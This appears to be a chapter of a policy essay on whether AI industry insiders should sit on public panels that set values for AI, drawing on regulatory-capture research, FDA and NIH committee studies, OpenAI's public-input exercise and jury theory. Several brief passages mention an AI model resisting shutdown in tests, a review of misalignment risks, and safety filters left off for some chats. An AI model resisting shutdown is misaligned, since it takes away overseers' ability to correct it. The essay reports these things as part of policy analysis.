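The Irish debate on electoral reform is the closest match to an AI engineer discussing limits on AI, because the insiders knew the subject and had a lot to lose. The evidence that they influenced lay members is suggestive but thin, and it comes from a panel with trained facilitators, rotating tables and secret ballots. An organiser who copies those safeguards can reasonably hope that one or two engineers on a panel of 40 will do little harm. Even if each engineer had three times the influence of a lay member, two of them would hold only about 14% of the total.

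When insiders form a larger minority, each needs much less extra influence for the group to match the lay members. Five engineers on a panel of 12 would hold half the influence if each carried 1.4 times the weight of a lay member. The Irish politicians spoke about 1.27 times as often as citizens by the lowest estimate, with a trained facilitator at every table.

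## How insiders can capture a panel, with or without a seat

*Capture* means control of a body's decisions by the group whose conduct the body exists to govern. The idea comes from research on regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) treat regulation as captured when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Capture is worse than influence. If five engineers on a panel of 12 persuade the other seven members with good arguments, they have influenced the panel, and may well have improved it, but they haven't captured it.

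This definition is hard to apply to a value-setting panel. Organisers convene the panel to find out what the public wants, so they have no independent record of the public interest to check its answer against. The regulation scholars Levine and Forrence offer a more usable test. They call regulators captured when self-interest leads them to adopt policies that an informed public would not support. For a panel, the equivalent is to ask what a similar group would have decided if it had been equally informed but free of the industry's influence.

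### Money, outlook and information

Money is the most familiar route to capture. A regulator may be lenient with a company that might hire her later, and a panel member may vote in favor of a company whose shares she owns.

But an industry can also win regulators over without paying them anything. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, studied the US agencies that loosened the rules for banks in the two decades before the crash of 2008. Banks had persuaded many officials that looser rules were good for the public, and Kwak argues that evidence was only part of the reason. People also tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, look up to or know socially, and for bank regulators these were often bankers. He calls this *cultural capture*. In 2010, staff of a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself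 to someone he thought was from the bureau. The person, who worked for the agency that regulated the company, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the decision they are making. In one experiment that Kwak describes, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak adds that status matters most when people find it hard to learn for themselves. Most lay members are in that position when an engineer explains how a model works.

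In *information capture*, a party gains control over a regulator's decisions through the volume of information it sends, which requires neither money nor admiration. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how companies overwhelm US regulators with letters, meetings, technical comments and appeals, all of which the agency must by law consider. Public interest groups run out of time and money to keep up, so the best-resourced party ends up dominating the result without having convinced anyone. According to Wagner, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

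A panel is easier to protect than an agency in this respect because no law requires it to read everything, but it also has far less time. Members of the Snohomish County assembly gave about 40 hours each, and reading a 300-page briefing pack at two minutes a page would have taken ten of those hours. Organisers can set a page limit, but whoever decides what to cut has a good deal of power over what the panel will know.

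### Capture and honest disagreement

An engineer's vote against a limit on AI looks the same whether she is protecting her employer or honestly thinks the limit is unwise. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part of his study was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology, a problem he never fully solved. Officials can nearly always give a respectable reason for a decision, and people cannot reliably say where their beliefs came from.

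Carpenter and Moss think observers diagnose capture far too readily. They compare diagnosing it to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's death, the police should talk to the son, but the argument would not be enough to convict him. Similarly, if a panel includes three AI researchers and recommends light rules, that is a reason to look more closely at how it worked, but it doesn't prove capture, because the panel could have reached the same conclusion without them.

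A pattern across many votes is better evidence than any single vote. If members with a financial tie to a company favour it more often than colleagues without one who judge the same question, the tie becomes a much more likely explanation for their votes. This comparison needs a body that votes often, publishes its votes and makes its members declare their interests. No value-setting panel for AI has produced nearly enough data, but US drug regulation has.

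### Which ties predict votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on whether to approve new medicines. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the *sponsor*, the company whose drug was under review, with members who had no ties to any affected company.

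Her results are odds ratios. If a member without ties votes for the sponsor with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio of 1.49 multiplies those odds by 1.49. The right-hand column of the table converts each ratio into a probability, assuming that members without ties favour the sponsor half the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
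|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The effect for members with ties to both sides is not statistically significant. Ties to the sponsor alone seem to matter, some much more than others. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) lists the more influential ties as owning part of the company, sitting on its advisory board or steering committee, and giving paid talks for it. Consulting, the most common tie at 34% of all declared conflicts, is not among them.

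These are still correlations, and companies presumably invite scientists who already like their products to join their advisory boards, so some of these members might have voted the same way unpaid. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises another possibility, that experts with industry ties know more about the drugs. But experts who work for several companies should also know more, and they voted much like everyone else.

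Biased votes don't necessarily change a committee's decision. At the median meeting, about 13% of those present had a declared conflict, which would be one or two people on a committee of 12. If each were ten percentage points more likely to back the sponsor, together they would add about a sixth of a vote. Even if all of them sat on the sponsor's advisory board, they would add about half a vote.

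Other studies had similar results. Pink Sheet reports that the consumer group Public Citizen studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found a weak link between some conflicts and votes. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed any outcomes, though Public Citizen still wanted members with large conflicts to step aside. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that also concluded that conflicts had little practical effect on results. None of these calculations can detect a conflicted member who persuades others, because removing her vote afterwards leaves theirs unchanged.

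The findings are a good reason to bar a company's employees, shareholders and paid advisers from a panel on that company's model, but a weaker reason to bar an academic who has had grants from several developers. The reassuring result about mixed ties probably doesn't hold for a panel that writes rules for every developer. When a committee reviews one company's drug, competitors may be better off if the drug fails, so a member with ties to both sides has opposing interests. Someone who owns shares in three AI companies has no such opposing interests if all three would profit from looser rules.

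### Lay seats with industry ties

Drug committees also reserve seats for non-scientists. The law requires each committee to include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has appointed patient representatives as well. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

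Of the consumer representatives affiliated with a group, 74% were founders, executive directors, board members or similar. Often nobody disclosed the connection at the meeting. The FDA's own form makes it easy to miss, because the section on such ties takes up about 2% of the form and is headed "Other Involvements". The true figures for drug-company funding are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as having none whenever they could not identify its donors.

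They did not test whether these representatives voted differently. A patient with a serious illness may want a new drug approved regardless of who funds her charity. But the seats exist to bring in a view from outside the industry, and the FDA's rules were written mainly with scientists' grants and consulting fees in mind.

An AI panel with a lay majority rule could have the same problem. If the organisers fill the lay seats by asking charities for nominations, they may get the director of a digital skills charity that depends on donations from AI companies. She doesn't build, sell or study AI, so neither a payroll ban nor an occupation ban would exclude her. Choosing lay members by lottery largely avoids the problem, because few people run charities.

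### Industry influence on AI policy

The number of company employees on an AI advisory body may be a poor measure of its independence. The EU bars all 60 experts on its scientific panel from working for an AI provider, but counting employees would miss any research grants from these companies or past jobs at them.

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with specialists in AI policy about how companies influence it. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees identified these channels most often:

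| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and promoting academics | 10 |
| Managing what information gets out | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

None of these channels requires a seat, so a rule about who may sit on a panel would not close most of the channels in the table. Companies may still value seats. One interviewee noted that a top aide to the leader of the US Senate went to work for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of the leader's forums on AI.

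Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence they had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate over regulation continues. Their numbers show what a small group of well-placed people had noticed. This helps identify where to look, but it does not measure how well any method of influence works. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* takes a harder line and calls for binding rules on contact between governments and the industry, drawing on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies.

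Several interviewees described something close to cultural capture. One said that companies promote "the builders" as the people who really understand AI and therefore know there is nothing to fear. Another thought that technical staff in congressional offices, some of whom companies help fund, make the most extreme regulation less likely. That may be an improvement if the extreme proposals were unworkable, but it could also mean that the staff share the industry's idea of what counts as extreme.

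### Choosing the questions

Agenda-setting came first on the list, and a small example shows why. Suppose 100 lay members, none of them insiders, are considering whether a chatbot should suggest doses of medicine. They could forbid it, allow it with a warning and a referral to a pharmacist, or allow it freely.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Forbid | Warn | Allow freely |
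| 35 | Allow freely | Warn | Forbid |
| 25 | Warn | Allow freely | Forbid |

The warning would beat a ban by 60 votes to 40 and beat free use by 65 to 35. But if the organisers ask only whether to forbid doses or allow them freely, free use wins by 60 to 40. The panel has then endorsed free use even though 65 members prefer the warning, and this happened with every member voting honestly and nobody deferring to an engineer. The organisers may have left the warning out to please a developer, or because they didn't think of it.

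Whoever runs a panel also decides whether to consult it. In the United States, about half of new drugs went before an FDA committee in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The reason is unclear. An AI developer could set up a well-chosen public panel and still keep control of the decisions that matter most to it, by consulting the panel on its chatbot's tone but not on whether to release a more powerful model.

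### Briefing the panel

Lay members depend on the people who brief them. Banning insiders increases that dependence, because nobody on the panel can then check a briefing from personal knowledge. Some members of the French climate convention felt that experts were steering them. They may have been wrong, and experts may also have steered other members who didn't notice.

When anyone can address a panel, many of those who come forward may have conflicts of interest. The FDA restricts who may vote on its drug committees much more tightly than who may speak to them, and their meetings include a public hearing at which patients, doctors and campaigners can speak. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* covers a review of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, in which 43% of the public speakers reported a conflict of interest. That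 is more than three times the median share among the people at the earlier meetings that Pham-Kanter studied, though the periods differ and the two studies may have counted conflicts differently.

Panels on AI usually turn to universities for neutral experts, which is sensible, but academia came up as a channel of industry influence in ten of the 17 interviews. Researchers often need a company's computers to study large models. Companies can also make the industry's view better known without changing anyone's mind, by giving advisory posts and professorships to academics who already agree with them. An organiser looking for a prominent expert may then find someone who gained that prominence with a company's help.

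At the Brussels assembly, the same two specialists advise the residents and help analyse the residents' proposals. If they misunderstood or left out something when advising, they would be unlikely to catch it when analysing the proposals.

Organisers with the budget can test for steering by splitting a panel at random into two groups, giving each a different set of competent briefers and comparing the recommendations. If the groups largely agreed, members and the public could be fairly confident that the choice of briefers had not decided the outcome. Cheaper precautions are to choose briefers who disagree and to let members call some witnesses of their own. Members can only call people they have heard of, so they need a long list from several sources rather than a short one from the developer.

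### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's 2025 consultation shows how much a company can control without placing anyone on the panel. OpenAI ran it to compare the Model Spec with what people around the world wanted.

**The questions.** About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 18 other countries. They did not read the Model Spec. Each saw five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI chose because reasonable people might disagree about the right reply. In one, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choice.

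According to *CoVal*, a follow-up by OpenAI staff (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a language model first generated different views of the ideal answer and then wrote the replies to fit them. Participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply, from −10 to +10, and could add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so a good new idea could not gather support as it could in Anthropic's exercise two years earlier, where participants voted on each other's statements.

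OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of replies, a random ranking would have matched theirs 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

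The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings may have matched participants' partly because of that training. Where that happened, the comparison would have hidden a gap between the document and the public's views, and nobody would have proposed a change to close it.

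**The proposals.** OpenAI used two methods to turn the biggest disagreements into proposed amendments, and in both, an employee or a model decided what a thousand people had meant. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

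OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the exercise could not reveal. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

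Some of these reasons are good. A participant who sees a single request for a persuasive political message may find it harmless, and has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such messages. OpenAI was also consulting participants and never promised that they would decide. It would therefore be a stretch to say that the company captured the panel, but it would be more misleading to call the amended Model Spec the public's choice.

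OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals and ask whether it had understood their views correctly, which it lists as a limitation of the work. It could evidently have reached many of the participants, because 685 came back for a later study, along with 297 new people. Hitzig and colleagues used that study to test the criteria for good replies. Participants comparing two replies preferred the one that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The study did not ask anyone about the amendments to the Model Spec.

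### When a language model does the summarising

A thousand people produce more text than a small team can read, so organisers will increasingly use language models to read it. In OpenAI's follow-up, the cleaned data held about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The team used a language model and some human review to reduce these to a core set of about four per request. It favoured highly rated criteria that did not conflict, so low-rated or conflicting ones could get lost.

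One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context. The core set includes advice to use simple analogies, but neither of these wishes. Hitzig and colleagues also published the full list, and they acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants. But anyone who read only the core set would not know that participants had disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

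The models doing this work may also favor some values over others. *Are We Aligned?* put questions from the 2022 survey of AI values to a range of language models and compared their answers with those of AI practitioners and the US public. When asked for the five most important of twelve values, the eight most consistent models chose the same five as the practitioners, leaving out performance, the public's second choice. The models' rankings of all twelve values had an average correlation of 0.79 with the practitioners' and 0.47 with the public's, where 1 is a perfect match.

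This lean was much weaker on other questions. When the models rated values in particular settings, such as banking or medicine, three of the eight were closer to the public than to practitioners. When two values conflicted, the models agreed closely with both groups. They also didn't act consistently on their stated values. When asked to rank software features, they often placed performance at or near the top. The human answers predate ChatGPT, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's models may differ.

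The study did not ask any model to summarise other people's opinions, so it does not show that language models will rewrite a panel's views to suit engineers. But a model that ranks fairness above performance might treat "it should just work" as a complaint about the product rather than a value, and leave it out of a summary. Human moderators made a similar judgement in Anthropic's 2023 exercise when they removed demands about product features. Organisers can check for this with little effort by having people summarise a random sample of the responses without seeing the model's version, and comparing the two.

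### Whether exclusion can hide insider control

A company could ban every AI worker from its panel, advertise the result as the voice of ordinary people, and still choose the questions, the briefers, the summary and the final text. Few people who hear about the result will ask who wrote the briefing pack, and the ban might even make them more willing to accept the result. In the Northern Irish survey, people were more willing to accept a decision when they saw the members as similar to themselves, and a panel of bus drivers and nurses looks more like the public than one with three engineers on it.

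When an insider has a seat, the other members know who she is, can ask who pays her and can take the answer into account. If she writes the briefing pack instead, she may have more influence and her name may appear nowhere. A membership rule is therefore worth little unless the organisers also publish who did the panel's other jobs and what interests they had. This is not an argument for giving insiders votes, since a company could seat engineers and control the agenda as well.

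Two reforms would do more to limit capture than a ban on insiders. Organisers could hire staff who do not answer to the developer, and they could give the panel a final vote on the text published in its name. The table shows how both reforms would apply to OpenAI's exercise.

| Step | Who controlled it in 2025 | With independent staff | With a final vote by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the requests | OpenAI | The company would lose control | No change, unless participants could add topics |
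| Writing the possible replies | Models instructed by OpenAI | The company would lose most of its control | No change |
| Turning answers into proposals | An OpenAI researcher and OpenAI's models | The company would lose most of its control | Participants could reject a proposal that misread them |
| Accepting or rejecting proposals | OpenAI's reviewers | No change | No change, unless the vote were binding |

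Independent staff would have to know enough about AI to write sensible questions, and many people who know that much have worked for AI companies or taken their money. If the developer pays the staff year by year, they may also hesitate to upset it. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI policy work and more technical expertise in government and civil society, both of which would help here. A fully independent team would also write its own moderation criteria, instead of agreeing on them with the developer as in Anthropic's 2023 exercise.

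A final vote takes less work. Participants who had already ranked replies to as many as 20 requests could have read a page of proposed amendments and marked each one "yes", "no" or "you have misunderstood us". The vote would have exposed mistakes in the summary, whether a person or a model had made them, but not a missing question, as the medicine doses example shows. Members therefore also need the right to propose amendments before they vote.

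Neither reform obliges a developer to do what the panel says. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab over its advisory committee's objections, which it could do because such committees only give advice. But the committee had voted in public on a specific question, so everyone could see that the agency had gone against it, and Congress investigated. OpenAI's participants never voted on a proposal, so nobody outside the company can say how many participants its reviewers overruled.

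## What a panel loses when insiders are kept out

Keeping insiders away from a panel may protect it from capture, but it may also leave the members writing rules for systems they don't understand. The case for including insiders has four premises:

1. Judgements about how AI should behave depend on facts about what the systems do and what a developer can enforce.
2. Insiders know these facts better than other people do.
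3. Their knowledge does most good inside the panel's deliberation.
4. The gain from their knowledge outweighs the harm from their bias.

All four premises must be true for the case to support giving insiders seats. If premise 3 is false, a panel could question insiders as witnesses without giving them seats.

### How facts get into a value judgement

Suppose a panel has to decide how a chatbot should handle questions about poisonous chemicals. The members quickly agree that helping a poisoner is far worse than turning away a chemistry student. The developer can't act on that value judgement alone, because a filter that catches poisoners also stops some students.

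Say the chatbot gets a million such questions a month, 100 of them from would-be poisoners, and the filter has three settings. If refusing a harmless question has a cost of 1 and answering a poisoner has a cost of $H$, the total cost of a setting is

$$H \times (\text{poisoners answered}) + (\text{harmless questions refused})$$

| Filter setting | Poisoners answered | Harmless questions refused | Cost if $H$ = 1,000 | Cost if $H$ = 10,000 | Cost if $H$ = 100,000 |
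|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 201,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Medium | 5 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 520,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 200,000 | 201,000 | 210,000 | 300,000 |

The loose setting is best if answering a poisoner is 1,000 times worse than refusing a student, the medium one if it is 10,000 times worse, and the strict one if it is 100,000 times worse. An engineer has no special authority over this ratio, $H$. But the members can't choose a setting without knowing how many mistakes each one makes, and learning this may change their minds about $H$. Someone who began by saying they would accept any number of wrong refusals to stop a poisoner might hesitate on learning that the strict filter refuses one harmless question in five.

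Factual claims can also involve value judgments. An engineer who tells the panel only that a filter "works" has already decided how many mistakes are acceptable. Even deciding that a test has run long enough depends on which errors the tester thinks matter. A week of testing may be plenty for a filter that blocks swearing but not for one that blocks poisoners, because people could die if the second is wrongly called safe. Philosophers of science call this problem *inductive risk*.

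Jane Doe, one of the interested experts Guerrero invents, shows how experience can affect someone's view of these errors. She has survived sexual assault and works with other survivors. She knows how much harm assault does and believes that false accusations are rare, so she may want universities to act on complaints that are merely more likely than not to be true. She and her critics could share basic values and still disagree about the standard of proof.

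Premise 1 is sound, but it undermines the proposal that experts should supply the facts and the panel should supply the values. An engineer's summary can contain her own $H$ whether she gives it as a member or as a witness. Members can guard against this by asking for the whole table instead of a verdict.

Panel members also need to know whether the developer applies a rule everywhere. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, a panel could have voted for such a filter, learned that one already existed and been satisfied. An engineer might have thought to ask which conversations it covered, though the length of the gap suggests that many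 engineers didn't.

### Knowledge that stays inside companies

Some of what a panel needs to know is not public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from its systems. For one review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), the reviewers worked from the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic published only a redacted version, so a panel would have had less evidence than these reviewers did.

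METR had wider access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

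This is good support for premise 2 as it applies to a company's own staff, but not as it applies to university researchers, who mostly lack access to the confidential information too. An employee on the panel presumably couldn't reveal her employer's secrets to the other 39 members, so she might vote based on evidence that she couldn't describe and nobody else could check. METR's arrangement suits a panel better, because an outsider sees the confidential material, reports what it implies and admits where the reader has to take this on trust.

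Access to the evidence doesn't settle every question either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An employee who sounded sure how to interpret it would mislead the panel.

Employees can also tell a panel things their employers would prefer not to emphasise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their company's most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements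 that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

A ban on company staff would exclude these critics along with the enthusiasts, even though critics who own shares would probably lose money if anyone acted on their warnings. However, the article doesn't show how common such views are, since people who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. The researcher Mills quotes is also anonymous, and an employee who would speak frankly to a journalist anonymously might say much less on a panel where everyone knew her name and employer.

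### Better informed and more biased

A test of premises 2 and 4 together would measure the knowledge and the bias of the same people. A study of medical research funding comes close. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of working scientists to score grant applications. A reviewer who studies the same problem as an applicant can judge the proposal better, but may also want that line of research to be funded.

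Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 NIH grant applications to the committees that considered them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To judge the quality of each application, she matched it to papers the applicant published soon afterwards and used the citations to those papers. She could do this even for rejected applications because scientists often apply to the NIH with research that is nearly finished, and publish it even if they get no money.

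Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so related applicants might do well purely on merit. To separate merit from influence, Li used the makeup of the committees. Each has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Both kinds are similarly qualified, but the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* confirms that such applicants were of similar quality. If those cited by more permanent members did better, the likely reason was the reviewers' influence.

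Li could then separate knowledge from bias, because they affect applicants differently. Better knowledge helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, whereas favouritism helps both. She found evidence of each:

- Every additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would.
- Quality and funding also went together more closely when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. The correlation was over 50% higher.
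- Treating these applicants as if no influential member knew their field would have lowered the quality of the research funded by 2% to 3%.

The net gain from keeping the related reviewers is therefore small. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts it at around 3% for the published version of the study, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). In the abstract, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

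Li's draft also contains a simple model of why a biased adviser can be worth hearing. In an example with invented numbers, projects are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the committee can earn 60 by spending its money elsewhere. Without advice it would reject every project, because the average one is worth only 50. An unbiased expert who can see each project's value recommends those above 60, which raises the committee's average return to 68. An expert who privately adds 20 points to projects in her own field recommends everything above 40. Those projects are worth 70 on average, so the committee should still take her advice, and its average return is 66. The committee does better to ignore her only when her bias exceeds 40 points.

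In this model the committee knows the expert has a stake, and the expert advises without voting. So the model supports listening to insiders whose interests are public, but not necessarily giving them seats.

The NIH results apply only partly to AI panels. Everyone on an NIH committee is a scientist, and Li compared close specialists with more distant ones. The gap in knowledge between an AI engineer and a bus driver is much wider, so the loss from excluding engineers could exceed 3%. The engineer's bias could also be larger, because engineers may own shares in AI companies, while NIH reviewers usually have no financial stake in the fields they favor. And Li could weigh knowledge against bias only because she could use later citations to measure quality. No similar count will show whether a chatbot's constitution had the right values.

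Insiders' bias may not favour their own field. Li notes that reviewers might mark down applicants they see as competitors. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own. That result gives organisers a reason not to assume that an engineer will be lenient towards AI.

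Bias can also do harm that a study of funding decisions will miss. Li points out in *When the experts are biased* that scientists who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their research and their applications. Lay members who expect the engineers to get their way might likewise stop reading the briefing material.

### Guerrero's case for keeping interested experts

In American courts, lawyers can ask a judge to remove jurors for a stated reason, and can remove a limited number without giving one. They use both powers to remove people with relevant experience. Guerrero would abolish most of these removals, drawing juries at random and excluding only people with narrow interests, such as a personal relationship with one of the parties or a stake in the outcome. Such people may know useful things, but he thinks their wishful thinking, deception and refusal to accept evidence would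 make verdicts worse overall.

He would keep jurors whose interests are broad, partly because he thinks nobody is neutral. When a party asked Leon Higginbotham, a Black judge, to withdraw from a race discrimination case, Higginbotham replied that Black lawyers had argued before white judges for years without demanding their removal. Everyone has a race, but people notice it as a source of bias only when it differs from what they expect. Similarly, an organiser who worries about an engineer's enthusiasm for AI may overlook a translator's dread of it, or the assumptions of someone who has never used a chatbot.

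Guerrero adds that distance from a problem can distort judgement as badly as closeness. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which jurors try a sailor for threatening to stick a knife in another man's guts and turn it around three times. Jurors who have never heard how sailors talk may take this for a real threat. A panel member could make the same kind of mistake after reading that a model resisted being shut down in a test, if she didn't know that researchers often design tests to provoke such behaviour. (An engineer who has read hundreds of these transcripts could make the opposite mistake and stop finding them alarming.)

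Finally, Guerrero argues that people who care about a problem have a reason to get the facts right. Jane Doe wants courts to convict people who commit sexual assault, which gives her no reason to want an innocent man in prison. She may be a more careful juror than someone who has never thought about the subject. Guerrero admits that this is an empirical question and that he is arguing without data.

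### From finding facts to choosing values

Juries and value-setting panels both depend on facts and value judgements. A jury's verdict can be right only if certain facts are true. Guerrero applies the same condition to laws, which succeed only if they address a real problem and reduce it. A panel's rule for a chatbot can fail in the same way. Jurors make value judgements when they decide whether a driver was careless or whether it was reasonable to fear a threat. Guerrero thinks ordinary citizens are good at this because they know what their community considers normal.

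His point about neutrality therefore applies to panels too, and may be even stronger there, because few jurors have a view about the defendant before a trial, but many people already have one about AI. His point about distance applies to the factual part of a panel's work, but not to questions such as how polite a chatbot should be, because a bus driver is at least as close to those questions as an engineer is.

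The argument about Jane Doe mostly doesn't apply to AI panels. On a jury, she must establish whether the defendant did it before her broad interest in punishing the guilty can determine her vote. But an engineer who thinks faster progress in AI will save lives can decide how to vote on limits to AI from that broad interest alone, while being perfectly honest and careful. So can a safety researcher who wants development to stop.

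This doesn't justify barring either of them, but organisers should care about how many such people a panel has, whereas Guerrero could leave that to chance. He suggests juries of 15 that need 13 votes for a verdict, so one or two biased jurors can't block it. A panel could use a similar threshold to stop a couple of insiders from vetoing a rule, though they could still persuade others to oppose it.

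### Witness or fellow member

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. When an engineer testifies to a panel, everyone hears her, the organisers can check her credentials and another expert can contradict her. If she is a member, she may make the same claim informally to seven people at a table. *The Problem of the Expert Juror* (2002) makes this objection about trials. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness and rebut her evidence, but they can't do this with a juror, and people outside the jury room usually don't learn what she told the other jurors.

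Guerrero concedes that where an expert could testify, that is probably a better way to use her knowledge than putting her on the jury. But he worries about people whom no court would call. American rules of evidence favour scientific and technical expertise, so a lung doctor could testify but a man who learned about drug gangs by belonging to one probably couldn't. Putting him on the jury may be the only way to bring his knowledge to the case.

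For AI panels, this reasoning favours different people from the usual ones. Any organiser would think first of inviting engineers and professors as witnesses, so a panel can get their knowledge without giving them seats. But it might miss people without credentials, such as a claimant who spent a year fighting an algorithm's decision.

Still, an insider who appears as a witness can't do everything she could as a member. She can only answer the questions she is asked, and lay members may not know which ones to ask. She may also have left by the time the panel changes "should avoid" to "must never" in a draft, when an insider on the panel would notice that the new wording rules out something harmless. Organisers can recover much of this by calling witnesses back to comment on the draft in front of everyone, with an opposing expert present. Panels have no lawyers, so the questioning may be weak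 without that second expert.

The second expert matters most when the first is negative. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators judged 97 research projects and could revise their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower scores than to raise it after seeing higher ones. If panel members react the same way, an engineer who says a rule will never work could lead the panel to reject it even if she is wrong.

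If insiders sit on a panel, organisers can make their claims easier to check. Guerrero mentions structured turn-taking, anonymous written comments and ways to check jurors' claims with outside experts. A facilitator could write down any technical claim that seems to be changing people's minds and put it to a witness before the vote. This would take a few minutes per claim, but someone at the table would have to recognise which claims are technical.

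A ban on insiders also removes less knowledge than one might expect. If 0.5% of adults are insiders, as assumed earlier, more than four in five panels of 40 would have none even without a ban, unless insiders were unusually keen to serve. Lifting the ban would therefore usually add no insiders, so anyone who thinks a panel needs their knowledge has to reserve seats for them or call them as witnesses.

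It makes sense to reserve only a few seats for insiders. Suppose each insider has an even chance of knowing a fact the panel needs, independently of the others. One insider gives the panel a 50% chance of learning it, two give 75% and three give 88%, while a tenth would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the tenth insider's vote counts as much as the first one's. The chances rise more slowly if the insiders are colleagues, because colleagues tend to know the same things. Two insiders from different employers would probably teach a panel more than five from the same company.

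## Annotators and red-teamers: who they are and whether insiders belong among them

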